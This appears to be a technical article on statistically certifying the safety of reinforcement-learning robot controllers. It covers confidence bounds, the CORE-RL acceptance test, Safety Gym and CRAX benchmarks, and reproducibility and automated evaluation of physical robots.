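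*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) combines the two remedies. After a first selection, it runs the remaining candidates on fresh scenarios, together with a reference controller that has access to the full state. Scenarios in which both succeed or both fail do not count towards the difference. It uses Clopper-Pearson bounds to estimate how often only the candidate succeeds and how often only the reference does, with a correction for the number of candidates. A candidate passes if it is at most five percentage points worse than the reference, at 95 per cent confidence across all candidates. Running both controllers on the same scenarios removes much of the noise. But the result is relative, so the tester also needs to know the reference's own failure rate to judge whether a candidate is safe.

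### Stopping early and statistical model checking

To avoid unnecessarily long tests, GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while a certificate still looks achievable. Their table of sample sizes does not justify this by itself, because each row is valid only if the tester chose N before seeing any results. Suppose a tester runs 45 episodes and, if there are too many failures, continues to 77, then 105, then 132, issuing a certificate as soon as the count is low enough. A controller that fails in exactly 5 per cent of episodes then has four chances to pass, and it gets a certificate about 20 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. Limiting the chance of wrongly issuing a certificate to 2.5 per cent at each of the four stages would keep the total chance within 10 per cent.

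In a sequential test, the results so far determine whether testing continues. The simplest kind rejects the controller at the first failure and certifies it after a set number of episodes without one. It needs no correction for stopping early, because an early stop can only lead to a rejection. It also rejects bad controllers quickly. A controller that fails in a fifth of its episodes is rejected after five episodes on average.

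Statistical model checking applies such tests to computer models of whole systems. A program simulates random runs and checks whether each satisfies a formal requirement, because examining every possible behaviour is impossible for most controllers with continuous inputs. This gives a statement about the probability of a violation, with a stated confidence. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) build this check into training in *SMC-ES*. Their program trains a controller on a small set of scenarios and tests it on random new ones. If it finds failures, it adds those scenarios to the training set, retrains and tests again. It stops when a test finds no failure or when it reaches its computing limit.

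Curcio and colleagues require a failure rate of at most 1 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. Under the zero-failure formula, 459 episodes without a failure would be enough, but they report that their controllers had to complete well over 1,000 in a row. The extra episodes matter because each round of retraining produces another candidate that could pass by chance, and the published proof does not explicitly account for earlier rounds. A controller with a failure rate of 1 per cent has only a 0.004 per cent chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a failure, so even over 200 rounds the total chance of accepting such a controller would stay below 1 per cent.

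The researchers also applied the check to 25 published controllers for four simulated walking or hopping robots, taken from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection of trained models. The safety requirement was that the robot never enter a state the task marks as unhealthy, such as a fall. Nineteen controllers did not pass. Reports on standard training methods typically give an average score over five to ten training runs, taken from the best results near the end of training. A rare fall hardly affects this average.

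A rejection here means that the program found at least one failure, not that the controller fails more than 1 per cent of the time. A controller that fails in only 0.2 per cent of episodes would still be rejected in about 86 per cent of 1,000-episode tests. The nineteen rejections show that these controllers can fail from ordinary starting states, but not how often they do.

The verification procedure comes from *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees* (Esposito, Leva and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to a model with 1,276 equations on an ordinary workstation. The number of episodes in such a test depends only on the failure rate and the confidence, so a more complicated system makes each episode slower but does not require more of them. SMC-ES as a whole takes much more computing time. Its humanoid controller took the equivalent of about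 10,900 hours on one processor core, while standard methods take between 5 and 20 hours with a graphics card. Most of the difference reflects the training method, which searches by trying random changes to the weights, so the figure is a poor guide to how long it takes to test an existing controller.

### Bounds on average cost

Counting failures discards information about how bad each one was. If the safety requirement limits the average cost, the tester needs a bound on an average instead. Hoeffding's inequality provides one for independent episodes whose cost always lies between a and b. With probability at least 1 − δ,

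true average ≤ observed average + (b − a) √[ln(1/δ) / (2N)].

The margin depends on the possible range, b − a, and not on how much the results vary. The bound is useful when the range is narrow. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a network whose proposed commands must pass a safety filter, and bounds the average share of proposals that the filter accepts. This share must lie between 0 and 1, so 1,000 episodes give a margin of 3.4 percentage points at 90 per cent confidence.

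An episode of 1,000 steps can have a total cost from 0 to 1,000, so the margin is a thousand times wider than for a share. It is 107 after 100 episodes and 24 after 2,000. Even after 2,000 episodes, a controller with a cost limit of 25 would need an observed average below 1 to show that its true average is within the limit. Rewards can have an even wider range. One controller tested by GS and colleagues earned an average reward of 21.7 over 10,000 episodes, but Hoeffding's inequality guaranteed only that the true average was above −278. That margin of 300 corresponds to an assumed range of 20,000. If the testers could have justified a range of 100, the same episodes would have given a margin of 1.5.

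Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. A controller could have a cost of 0 in 98 per cent of episodes and 1,000 in the other 2 per cent. Its average cost would be 20, yet 100 episodes would have a 13 per cent chance of all showing a cost of zero. No method can rule out such a controller from 100 episodes unless something limits how high the cost of unseen episodes could be.

The rest of the margin comes from ignoring the observed variation, and a tighter method can recover much of it. Haroon and Fleming used an empirical Bernstein bound for their tests of finished controllers. Its margin has two parts:

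√[2V ln(2/δ) / N] + 7(b − a) ln(2/δ) / [3(N − 1)],

where V is the variance of the observed costs. The range appears only in the second part, which shrinks in proportion to N instead of its square root. For costs between 0 and 1,000 and δ = 0.1, that part is 71 after 100 episodes but only 3.5 after 2,000. This is why the researchers ran 2,000 new episodes per controller when they already had 100. With the larger sample, the highest bound for any of the five controllers on the Ant task was 5.8, against a budget of 20.

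### What 90 per cent confidence means

If many testers repeated the whole procedure at 90 per cent confidence, at most 10 per cent of them would calculate a bound below the controller's true failure rate. The true rate is a fixed number, and the probability is over the draw of the test sample, as *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* specifies. A certificate at 90 per cent confidence therefore does not mean that the controller has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. The 10 per cent is a share of all testers, including those who issue no certificate, so the error rate among issued certificates can be much higher.

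Haroon and Fleming measured the difference. Their certificates concern training data, but the statistical logic is the same. They knew the true composition of every selection, so they could repeat the procedure with 6,000 random samples per task and check each certificate against it.

| Task | Samples that led to a certificate | Samples that led to a wrong certificate | Share of certificates that were wrong |
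|---|---|---|---|
| CarRun | nearly 100% | 0.3% | under 1% |
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |

The second column of figures never exceeds 10 per cent, so the guarantee holds on every task. On PointGoal2, however, all 283 certificates the procedure issued were wrong. Every selection it tested there was too unsafe to qualify, so it could issue a certificate only when a sample happened to contain fewer failures than the true rate would predict.

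A test that rarely passes an unsafe controller can still certify many of them if most of the controllers tested are unsafe. Suppose 1,000 controllers take the 45-episode test. Of these, 100 fail in 1 per cent of episodes, and the other 900 fail in 6 per cent, just above the limit. About 64 of the safe controllers pass, and so do about 56 of the unsafe ones. Nearly half of the certified controllers are therefore unsafe, although the test passed only 6 per cent of the unsafe ones.

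The share of wrong certificates is at most δ divided by the probability of issuing a certificate. If a procedure certifies 65 per cent of the time with δ = 0.1, at most 15 per cent of its certificates are wrong. If it certifies 5 per cent of the time, the limit is 200 per cent, which is no help. Haroon and Fleming tried to estimate this limit from a single sample, since a real user has only one. The estimated limit held in all 24 cases where the procedure certified at least a tenth of the time, but in only one of the 16 where it certified less often.

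A buyer therefore needs to know how many controllers a tester rejected as well as which ones passed. Repeating the test on new episodes also helps. In the example of 1,000 controllers, a second test of 45 episodes would leave about 40 good controllers and 3 or 4 bad ones, reducing the unsafe share from nearly half to about 8 per cent.

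## What does a full black-box test of a controller look like?

In October 2026, GS and colleagues, from IIT Madras and the telecoms company Ericsson, combined these steps into a complete acceptance test, CORE-RL, and ran it on twelve controllers. They designed it for a buyer who has only black-box access to the controller. That buyer faces two risks. The vendor may have trained the controller for a different purpose, for instance by ignoring a safety limit that would have slowed it down. Or the controller may meet the buyer's requirements in a perfect simulator but fail on a machine with imperfect sensors and motors.

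CORE-RL deals with these risks in turn. The buyer first runs the controller in a simulator with no added noise, and rejects it unless the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is at most 5 per cent. The buyer then repeats the test under noise, delays and other disturbances. GS and colleagues treat the conditions in which the controller still passes as its operating domain.

### Why an unfinished task counts as a failure

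An episode fails if its total cost exceeds the budget or the robot does not complete its task. If the test counted only safety violations, a controller could pass by ending the episode early, because cost builds up only while the episode is running. For example, a walking robot could pass by falling over immediately. With a budget of 100 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, an episode that ends within 100 steps cannot exceed the budget, even if every step is unsafe.

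In the experiments, one controller operated Ant, a four-legged robot with a speed limit. With clean sensors, it exceeded its safety budget in 99.8 per cent of episodes. When the testers added noise to its sensor readings, it stayed within budget in all 10,000 episodes, but it failed at its task in 94 per cent of them, up from 1.5 per cent. A test that counted only safety violations would therefore have ranked the least safe controller in the study among the safest when its sensors were noisy.

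In the Goal tasks, a robot cannot end the episode early. *ROSARL* (2023) explains that in the original version, touching a hazard does not stop the episode. There, the combined failure event mainly detects a robot that never moves.

### Twelve controllers on three tasks

GS and colleagues used three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In the Ant task, the robot earns reward by running forwards and incurs a cost whenever it breaks the speed limit. PointGoal is the Goal task with eight hazards and the simplest robot. CarGoal is the same task with a robot that steers by driving its two wheels at different speeds.

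They trained one controller per task with each of four methods, using the open-source library OmniSafe (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). Two of the methods, PPO and TRPO, optimise only for reward and limit how much the controller's behaviour can change in each update. The other two, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, add a Lagrangian penalty with a limit of 25 on the average cost. Every controller was a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each training run lasted ten million steps and used seed 0.

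The testers then froze the controllers and ran 10,000 episodes in every condition. They set the budget at 100, so a Goal robot could spend up to a tenth of an episode inside hazards. They calculated Clopper-Pearson bounds at 90 per cent confidence, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of conditions in each series, usually nine. The results without noise were as follows.

| Task | Method | Task unfinished | Over budget | Failed | Upper bound | Verdict |
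|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO | 15.6% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% | fail |
| Ant | PPO-Lag | 1.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | fail |
| Ant | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | fail |
| Ant | TRPO-Lag | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | pass |
| CarGoal | PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | fail |
| CarGoal | PPO-Lag | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% | fail |
| CarGoal | TRPO | 0.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 20.6% | fail |
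| CarGoal | TRPO-Lag | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | fail |
| PointGoal | PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% | fail |
| PointGoal | PPO-Lag | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | fail |
| PointGoal | TRPO | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.1% | fail |
| PointGoal | TRPO-Lag | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | pass |

Only the TRPO-Lag controllers for Ant and PointGoal passed, with bounds of 1.04 and 3.28 per cent respectively. (GS and colleagues give 1.04 per cent for both tasks in their discussion, but that is the Ant figure.) The PPO and TRPO controllers completed the two Goal tasks in every episode, so they would have passed a test of task performance alone. The PPO-Lag controllers for the same tasks would have passed a test of safety alone.

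TRPO-Lag on CarGoal would have passed either of those tests alone but failed the combined one. It left the task unfinished in 164 episodes and went over budget in 300, with four episodes in both groups. That makes 460 failures and an upper bound of 5.10 per cent, just above the threshold. Without the Bonferroni correction for nine conditions, the bound would have been about 4.9 per cent and the controller would have passed. A buyer who needed only the noise-free result would have had no reason to apply that correction. A "fail" in CORE-RL therefore means that the test did not show a failure rate below 5 per cent, though the true rate may still be lower.

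### The map of tolerated noise

For the second stage, the testers added random errors to the sensor readings, the motor commands or both. They scaled the errors to the range of each reading or command, so a noise level of 0.05 means errors of about 5 per cent of the range. This is how often the TRPO-Lag controller failed on PointGoal with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise:

| | No sensor noise | Sensor noise 0.05 | Sensor noise 0.10 |
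|---|---|---|---|
| No motor noise | 2.9% | 38.9% | 67.4% |
| Motor noise 0.05 | 3.1% | 39.7% | 67.3% |
| Motor noise 0.10 | 3.0% | 39.6% | 68.2% |

Motor noise made almost no difference, but sensor noise of 5 per cent, the lower level tested, raised the failure rate from about 3 to 39 per cent. The controller passed only in the three conditions without sensor noise, which could not occur on a physical robot because real sensors always have some noise. The controller might tolerate sensor noise of 1 per cent, but the testers tried nothing between zero and 5 per cent.

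The 5 per cent figure is also hard to interpret for a real sensor. Ji and colleagues list the readings from the robots' accelerometers, gyroscopes and other body sensors as having no upper or lower limit, so there is no range to take a percentage of. GS and colleagues must have used some finite range, but they do not state which. Without that range, a buyer cannot compare the map with a sensor's data sheet.

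Noise also changed which controller had the lowest failure rate. With sensor noise of 0.05, TRPO-Lag failed 39 per cent of the time on PointGoal, compared with 26 per cent for plain TRPO. Most of TRPO-Lag's failures were unfinished tasks, and it went over budget in 11 per cent of episodes, compared with 25 per cent for TRPO. Combining the two kinds of failure gives a stalled robot the same weight as one that drives through hazards. If the buyer considers a stall a nuisance and driving through hazards an accident, they should look at the two rates separately, which the published results allow.

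The other robots handled sensor noise no better. At the same noise level, the TRPO-Lag controllers failed in 74 per cent of CarGoal episodes and 92 per cent of Ant episodes. Motor noise also raised Ant's failure rate, from 0.8 per cent to 13 per cent at the 0.05 level and 36 per cent at 0.10.

On CarGoal, GS and colleagues also changed the robot and its surroundings. TRPO-Lag's failure rate stayed between 4.6 and 5.3 per cent when they made the robot 25 per cent lighter or heavier, or changed the friction by the same amount. Changing the layout of the task, even with perfect sensors, raised the rate to 19 per cent for changes labelled "mild" and 16 per cent for those labelled "hard". The other three controllers also failed more often in the mild layouts than in the hard ones, so the labels are a poor guide to difficulty. Plain PPO failed in 91 per cent of episodes with mild changes.

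In the detailed results of GS and colleagues, the TRPO-Lag controller for CarGoal passed in seven of the nine conditions where its commands arrived one, two or five steps late, and in none of the three without a delay. These results contradict their statement that the controller is not reliable when its commands are delayed. The longest delay lowered its average reward from 23.4 to 18.6, so the robot may have reached fewer goals and crossed fewer hazards on the way.

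Some of the boundaries on the CarGoal map are due to chance. In one series of nine mild disturbances, the observed failure rates were all between 4.4 and 4.8 per cent, averaging 4.65. The controller passed a condition if it failed in at most about 450 of 10,000 episodes. If its true failure rate were 4.65 per cent in every condition, it would have roughly a one-in-four chance of passing each time. It passed two of the nine and failed the noise-free condition, which should have been the easiest. These results are not good evidence that the robot is safer with a little noise. When a controller is this close to the threshold, the practical choice is to run more episodes or treat the whole region as uncertified.

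The correction for multiple tests covers each series separately. The PointGoal map combines three series, one for each type of noise, so the chance of at least one undeserved pass on it can be as high as 30 per cent.

### Did the "adversarial" test find a worst case?

The third type of disturbance in CORE-RL is a bounded "adversarial" one, which changes each reading and command by no more than a fixed amount. An adversarial disturbance is normally chosen to do as much harm as possible within a limit, so a controller that survives the worst one should survive anything milder.

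On PointGoal, the disturbance had almost no effect. TRPO-Lag's failure rate was 2.9 per cent without it and never above 3.1 per cent with it, at levels up to 0.06. Uniform random noise with a limit of 0.05, however, raised the rate to 25 per cent. If the two scales are the same, an adversary allowed to go up to 0.06 could do at least that much damage by copying the random noise, so the testers did not find anything close to the worst case.

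The Ant results suggest that deliberate disturbances and random noise may be measured on different scales for sensors. A deliberate sensor disturbance of 0.06 led to failures in 3.1 per cent of episodes, while random sensor noise of 0.05 led to failures in 91 per cent. For motor commands, the failure rates were almost the same, at 3.5 and 3.4 per cent, but a deliberate attack that does no more harm than random noise of similar size is weak. GS and colleagues explain that their method needs no access to the controller's weights, but not how it chooses a disturbance at each step. Passing this series of tests shows that a controller tolerates those particular disturbances, and a buyer should not treat it as protection against the worst one.

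A real search for the worst case is more demanding. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduces two attacks on a controller's observations. At each step, the first attack searches, within a set limit, for the false reading that will lead the controller to the action predicted to be most dangerous. The second searches for the reading that will lead to the action with the highest predicted reward. This second attack works because reward and danger often go together, as when a robot takes a short cut through a hazard. It is also hard to notice, because the robot appears to be doing its job well.

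Liu and colleagues proved that the best deterministic attack raises the expected cost at least as much as any random disturbance within the same limit. But their method for finding strong attacks requires the controller's weights, because it traces how a small change in the reading affects the controller's output and the predicted cost. A buyer without the weights can only try many disturbances and keep the most harmful ones, which takes more episodes and may still miss the worst.

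### A budget of 25 in training and 100 in testing

The Lagrangian controllers trained with a cost limit of 25, but GS and colleagues tested them with a budget of 100. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) specifies that the usual limit of 25 in this benchmark applies to the mean cost. The budget of 100 applies to every episode, so a higher number is reasonable.

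However, the two controllers that passed exceeded their training limit. Over 10,000 noise-free episodes, TRPO-Lag averaged a cost of 29.7 on Ant and 29.3 on PointGoal. Training does little to keep a controller well below the limit. Liu and colleagues prove that when breaking a cost limit would earn more reward, the best controller that stays within the limit has an expected cost exactly equal to it. A small training error can then push the finished controller over the limit.

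The choice of 100 as the budget largely decided the verdicts. GS and colleagues recalculated the TRPO-Lag results with other budgets and averaged the upper bounds over the nine conditions in each series. The table gives the averages for the "adversarial" series. This series had so little effect on the Goal tasks that their averages should be close to the noise-free figures.

| Budget per episode | Ant | CarGoal | PointGoal |
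|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 79.5% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| 50 | 37.6% | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| 250 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 1.5% |

All three averages are far above the 5 per cent threshold with a budget of 50 and below it with a budget of 250. GS and colleagues also tried budgets of 1,000 and 1,500. No episode of 1,000 steps can exceed these, so only unfinished tasks count as failures at those budgets.

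GS and colleagues describe the budget as the client's decision, but give no reason for choosing 100 steps in their own experiments. In real use, the budget has to depend on the machine. If the motor overheats after 60 steps in a wet patch, the budget should be below 60, and a certificate for 100 is irrelevant. The buyer also needs to fix the budget before seeing any results, because otherwise anyone who wants a pass can raise it until the controller passes.

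### A reward guarantee of −278

CORE-RL also calculates a lower bound on the average reward, to show that the controller is useful as well as safe. For TRPO-Lag on PointGoal, this was the −278 mentioned earlier. A robot that never moves earns about zero, so a controller could meet this bound and still do much worse than a robot that stays still.

The margin of 300 implies an assumed reward range of 20,000. With nine conditions, δ is 0.1/9, so the square-root term in Hoeffding's inequality is 0.015 for 10,000 episodes. Dividing 300 by 0.015 gives 20,000.

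The testers used the same range for Ant, where it weakens the guarantee less. Ant's average reward was 2,863, and subtracting 300 still leaves a useful guarantee of 2,563. On PointGoal, the same margin is more than ten times the reward, since even the controllers that ignored safety averaged only about 27. The margin for cost was 15, which corresponds to a range of 1,000, the true maximum for an episode of 1,000 steps. PointGoal's average cost was 29.3, so its upper bound was 44.3, which is still informative. The distance that the PointGoal robot can travel in an episode would have justified a much narrower range for reward.

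A useful reward bound matters because the combined failure event is a poor measure of how well a robot does its job. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022) describes the aim of the Goal task as reaching as many goals as possible. GS and colleagues count the task as unfinished if the robot fails to reach the goal, and a single arrival appears to be enough. With evenly spread noise of 0.10 on both sensors and motors, plain TRPO's average reward on PointGoal fell from about 27 to 4.6, but it left the task unfinished in only 4.4 per cent of episodes. A buyer who needs 20 deliveries an hour should include that requirement in the failure event.

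### One seed per method

The experiment includes only one controller per method on each task, so its results are not enough to conclude that TRPO-Lag is a safer training method than PPO-Lag. Training with another seed might have reversed the order.

In earlier work, Ji and colleagues also trained PPO-Lag on the Ant task with a cost limit of 25, using several seeds and a different code library, and measured an average cost of 5.4. The PPO-Lag controller in CORE-RL exceeded a cost of 100 in 80 per cent of its episodes, so its average cost was at least 80. The difference could come from the seed, the code or the settings, but we can't tell which from one controller.

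This does not weaken the test for a buyer, who receives only one controller. If the vendor retrains that controller, the new one needs its own test.

### What a buyer may infer from a pass

The pass on PointGoal applies only to this exact controller in this simulator, with clean sensors and starting layouts drawn at random in the same way. Under those conditions, at 90 per cent confidence, the controller will fail in no more than 3.28 per cent of episodes. It fails an episode if it spends more than 100 steps in hazards or does not reach the goal.

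Whether 3.28 per cent is good enough depends on the use. A robot that completes 100 episodes a day could fail about three times a day, and its certificate would still be valid. With a threshold of 2.5 per cent, only the Ant controller would have passed, and with a threshold of 1 per cent, neither controller would have.

A buyer can make the statement more useful by basing the test's budget on the damage the machine can withstand, its noise levels on the sensors' data sheets, and its layouts on the site where the machine will work. GS and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tried the procedure in a real deployment, so a pass in simulation is best treated as permission to begin supervised trials on the real machine. Many rejections are easier to interpret. A vendor of the PPO-Lag controller for Ant could truthfully have said that it was trained under a safety limit, but 10,000 episodes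 without added noise were more than enough to show that it routinely exceeded four times that limit.

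## What makes a safety benchmark reproducible?

The CORE-RL team took its robots, hazards and cost rules from Safety-Gymnasium, so another laboratory can set up the same tasks without guessing at the details. When Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in November 2019, papers on safe learning used different environments and scoring methods, which made their results hard to compare.

Safety Gym combined three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty into 18 environments with dangers. Ray and colleagues also proposed a rule for ranking controllers: one that breaks its cost limit ranks below every one that keeps it, however much reward it earns. They trained controllers with five existing methods, using three seeds per environment, and expressed the results relative to plain PPO, which ignores safety. These are the averages over all 18 environments:

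| Method | Reward | Cost above the budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.33 | 0.02 |

CPO (constrained policy optimization), a method from 2017, did surprisingly badly. It recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update to stay within the limit throughout training, but its controllers' excess over the limit was 59 per cent of PPO's, compared with 2 or 3 per cent for the Lagrangian methods. Achiam was also the lead author of the paper that introduced CPO, so the result counted against the team's own work. The Lagrangian methods traded reward for safety, earning at most a third as much as PPO.

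Safety-Gymnasium followed in 2023 and became the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026). Its simulations run mostly on ordinary processors, which limits how many training runs a laboratory can do. CRAX, released in June 2026, runs similar simulations on a graphics processor and reaches 25 to 180 times as many steps per second. The team's full set of experiments took two weeks on one graphics processor and would have taken nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

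Those experiments covered eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with seven safe-learning methods and plain PPO for comparison. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds, ran every final controller for 128 episodes, and counted a result as safe if the average cost was below 25. No method was best overall. P3O, which raises its penalty when the controller exceeds the cost limit, had the highest reward among safe methods in 8 of the 24 combinations of task and level, more than any other method, but it was safe in only 17. PPO-Lag was safe in 23 and had the highest reward among safe methods in two.

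The team also tracked cost during training for four of the methods. On a task where a humanoid robot must move forward without breaking a speed limit, three of the four exceeded the budget during training, and P3O's average excess was larger than the budget itself. The fourth, FOCOPS, stayed within the budget throughout but barely learned the task. All four ended within the budget, so final costs alone would not show these differences.

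### Many seeds or many episodes

CRAX helps researchers decide which training method tends to produce better controllers, whereas a buyer wants to know how often one particular controller fails. These questions need different experiments, because results vary for two reasons: different seeds give different controllers, and each controller has good and bad episodes. Let B be the variance between the average costs of controllers from different seeds, and W the variance between episodes of one controller. If a researcher tests K controllers for n episodes each, the overall average has a variance of

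B/K + W/(K × n).

The square root of this is the typical error in an estimate of the method's average cost. For a single controller, the typical error is √(W/n), which does not depend on K. Suppose that average cost has a standard deviation of 15 across controllers, and that cost has a standard deviation of 30 across episodes of the same controller.

| Experiment | Typical error for the method | Typical error for one controller |
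|---|---|---|
| 10 seeds, 128 episodes each | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 seeds, 10,000 episodes each | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| 40 seeds, 32 episodes each | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 1 seed, 10,000 episodes | 15.0 | 0.3 |

Running 10,000 episodes per controller instead of 128 makes the measurement of each controller about nine times more precise, but it hardly improves the comparison of methods. Spreading the original 1,280 episodes over 40 seeds improves that comparison but makes the measurement of each controller less precise.

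To measure how many seeds a comparison needs, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task. With two seeds, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence averaged about 90 per cent of the mean score. It fell to 40 per cent with three seeds and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the margin was narrower with three seeds than with twenty, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. Safety Gym's results used only three seeds per environment, but its finding about CPO is based on 54 training runs per method and a large gap. That makes it more reliable than a ranking on any single task.

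CRAX is much less informative about individual controllers. By the Clopper-Pearson method, 128 episodes are enough to certify a failure rate below 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence if no more than two fail. But CRAX's main results are average costs, which do not show how often any one controller went over budget. CORE-RL is more informative about individual controllers than about methods, because it runs 10,000 episodes per controller but uses only one seed per method.

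A ranking of methods also depends on their settings. PPO's clip setting limits how far one update can change the controller. On a task where a robot pushes a block, lowering this setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three methods to about 81, from between 25 and 34, and put them ahead of FOCOPS. Anyone repeating a comparison of methods therefore has to use the same settings, whereas repeating a measurement of a finished controller requires only the controller and the test.

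### What another laboratory needs

| What to publish | Why a repeat needs it |
|---|---|
| The weights | Retraining gives a different controller. |
| The input scaling, any safety filter and any randomness in the output | Without them, the same weights give different commands. |
| The simulator and its version | An update can change the physics or the task. |
| The cost definition, budget and failure event | The same behaviour can pass under one definition and fail under another. |
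| The starting states, or the rule and random seeds that generate them | Some layouts are harder than others. |
| The stopping rule | A longer episode leaves more time to fail. |
| The outcome of every episode | Other people can recount the failures or apply their own budget. |

Naming the task is not enough to make a benchmark result reproducible. CRAX also has a task called Goal, but its first level has twelve hazards instead of eight, and the cost rises as the robot gets closer to a hazard's centre instead of being 1 for every unsafe step. Tomilin and colleagues warn that scores on the two versions are not comparable. They aligned one task, a speed limit for the four-legged Ant robot, but only after switching off reward rescaling and fixing the episode length at 1,000 steps.

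A second laboratory that has everything in the table can replay a simulated test and should get the same failures in the same episodes, as long as its hardware and software do the arithmetic in the same way. If the original seeds are missing, the laboratory can repeat the test with new ones, and the results should agree to within sampling error. For a controller that fails in 2.87 per cent of episodes, two independent tests of 10,000 episodes each should differ by less than half a percentage point 95 per cent of the time. With 100 episodes each, they could easily differ by four percentage points.

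In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) re-examined a published image classifier. They had its weights, but the released code did not fix the seed for its random noise, so they could not reproduce the published table exactly. Instead, they ran a new test with recorded seeds.

Differences in software and hardware can also change a result. ARCH-COMP, an annual contest for programs that try to prove controllers safe, reduces this problem with containers, which package a program with the software it depends on. In the 2026 contest, four tools attempted 12 problems, and a server ran every tool on the same hardware (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Each problem includes a trained network, equations for the machine it controls, a range of starting states and an exact requirement. In one, a network controls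 a car's speed, and the tool must prove that the gap to the car ahead stays safe for five seconds when that car suddenly slows down.

The code and submitted results are public, but one tool, immrax, solves a slightly different problem under the same name. Most of the controllers update their commands at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second, and immrax can only handle controllers that respond continuously.

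### Fixing the test before seeing the results

Testers can fix the failure event and the test cases in advance to rule out the possibility that they tried several events and kept the one that gave the best result. Publishing everything about the test would not reveal such a choice. Khilji and colleagues fixed both in advance in an experiment with three PPO-Lag controllers on the harder level of Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task. They also saved each network with its input scaling and recorded the simulator version. They used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise of a known size, in this case to the controller's commands, and calculates how much a small deliberate shift could change the outcome.

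In an earlier study, the researchers counted an episode as a success if the robot reached its goal before incurring any cost, but they could not show that this happened at least half the time. After a pilot with 16 seeds, each of which fixes a starting layout, they switched to an easier criterion, which requires the robot to incur no cost until it reaches its first goal or completes 500 steps. They listed 256 test seeds before running the final evaluation, and an audit confirmed that none of them had appeared in development or in the earlier study.

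Each controller ran with two versions of the noise and succeeded in 187 to 211 of the 256 layouts. With luck and the deliberate shift allowed for, every success rate was at least 56 per cent. Because the layouts were new, the researchers could not have fitted the event to these results. But the event was easy to satisfy, since a robot that never moved would have passed, and in 59 per cent of the successes the robot ran out of time without reaching a goal. Khilji and colleagues state that their certificate does not cover completing the task.

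The certificate also applies only to the average over those 256 layouts, not to layouts in general. The researchers published their protocol, results and software versions, but stored a summary of each run instead of every step, so an auditor can check the totals but not replay the choices behind them.

### Physical robots

Nobody can replay a run on a physical robot exactly, because the objects never return to quite the same positions and the motors warm up and wear. Testers can only repeat the test under similar conditions. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) automates this for robot arms that open drawers, move a toy aubergine and fold a cloth. One trained model detects from a camera image whether the robot succeeded, and another controls the arm to put the objects back. In a 24-hour trial of about 850 episodes, the system needed human help three times.

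The researchers compared the automated results with tests run by people, using six controllers, five tasks and 50 runs of each combination. The correlation between the two sets of success rates averaged 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The two methods also produced almost the same ranking of the controllers, differing only in the order of those with nearly equal success rates.

A high correlation is good evidence that the system's rankings are right but weak evidence that its failure rates are accurate, since the correlation would be just as high if the system overstated every success rate by ten percentage points. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 runs closely and found that the system had recorded three failures as successes. That is 6 per cent, more than the total failure rate that CORE-RL allows. The system also discards and repeats any run in which a motor fails, which often happens after the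 arm has hit something. This is reasonable in a test of skill, but a safety test should count those collisions.

Automatic judges have trouble with other robots and tasks too. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 AI models that interpret images on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of the shares of successes and failures it judged correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. On assembly tasks that depend on physical contact, no model exceeded 0.60, and when the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to judge the attempt a success. AutoEval's judge may be more accurate because its developers trained it on about 1,000 images for the task at hand, but Navasardyan and colleagues note that nobody reported its accuracy separately.

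Zhou and colleagues also tested how well their results repeat by measuring one controller nine times in a row, with 50 runs each time. The first seven success rates stayed within about ten percentage points of their average, a spread that chance alone would produce with 50 runs. After about eight hours the success rate fell, which the researchers attribute to overheated motors. They now pause the robots for 20 minutes every six hours. Without the repeated measurements, a controller tested in the evening would have looked worse than one tested in the morning.

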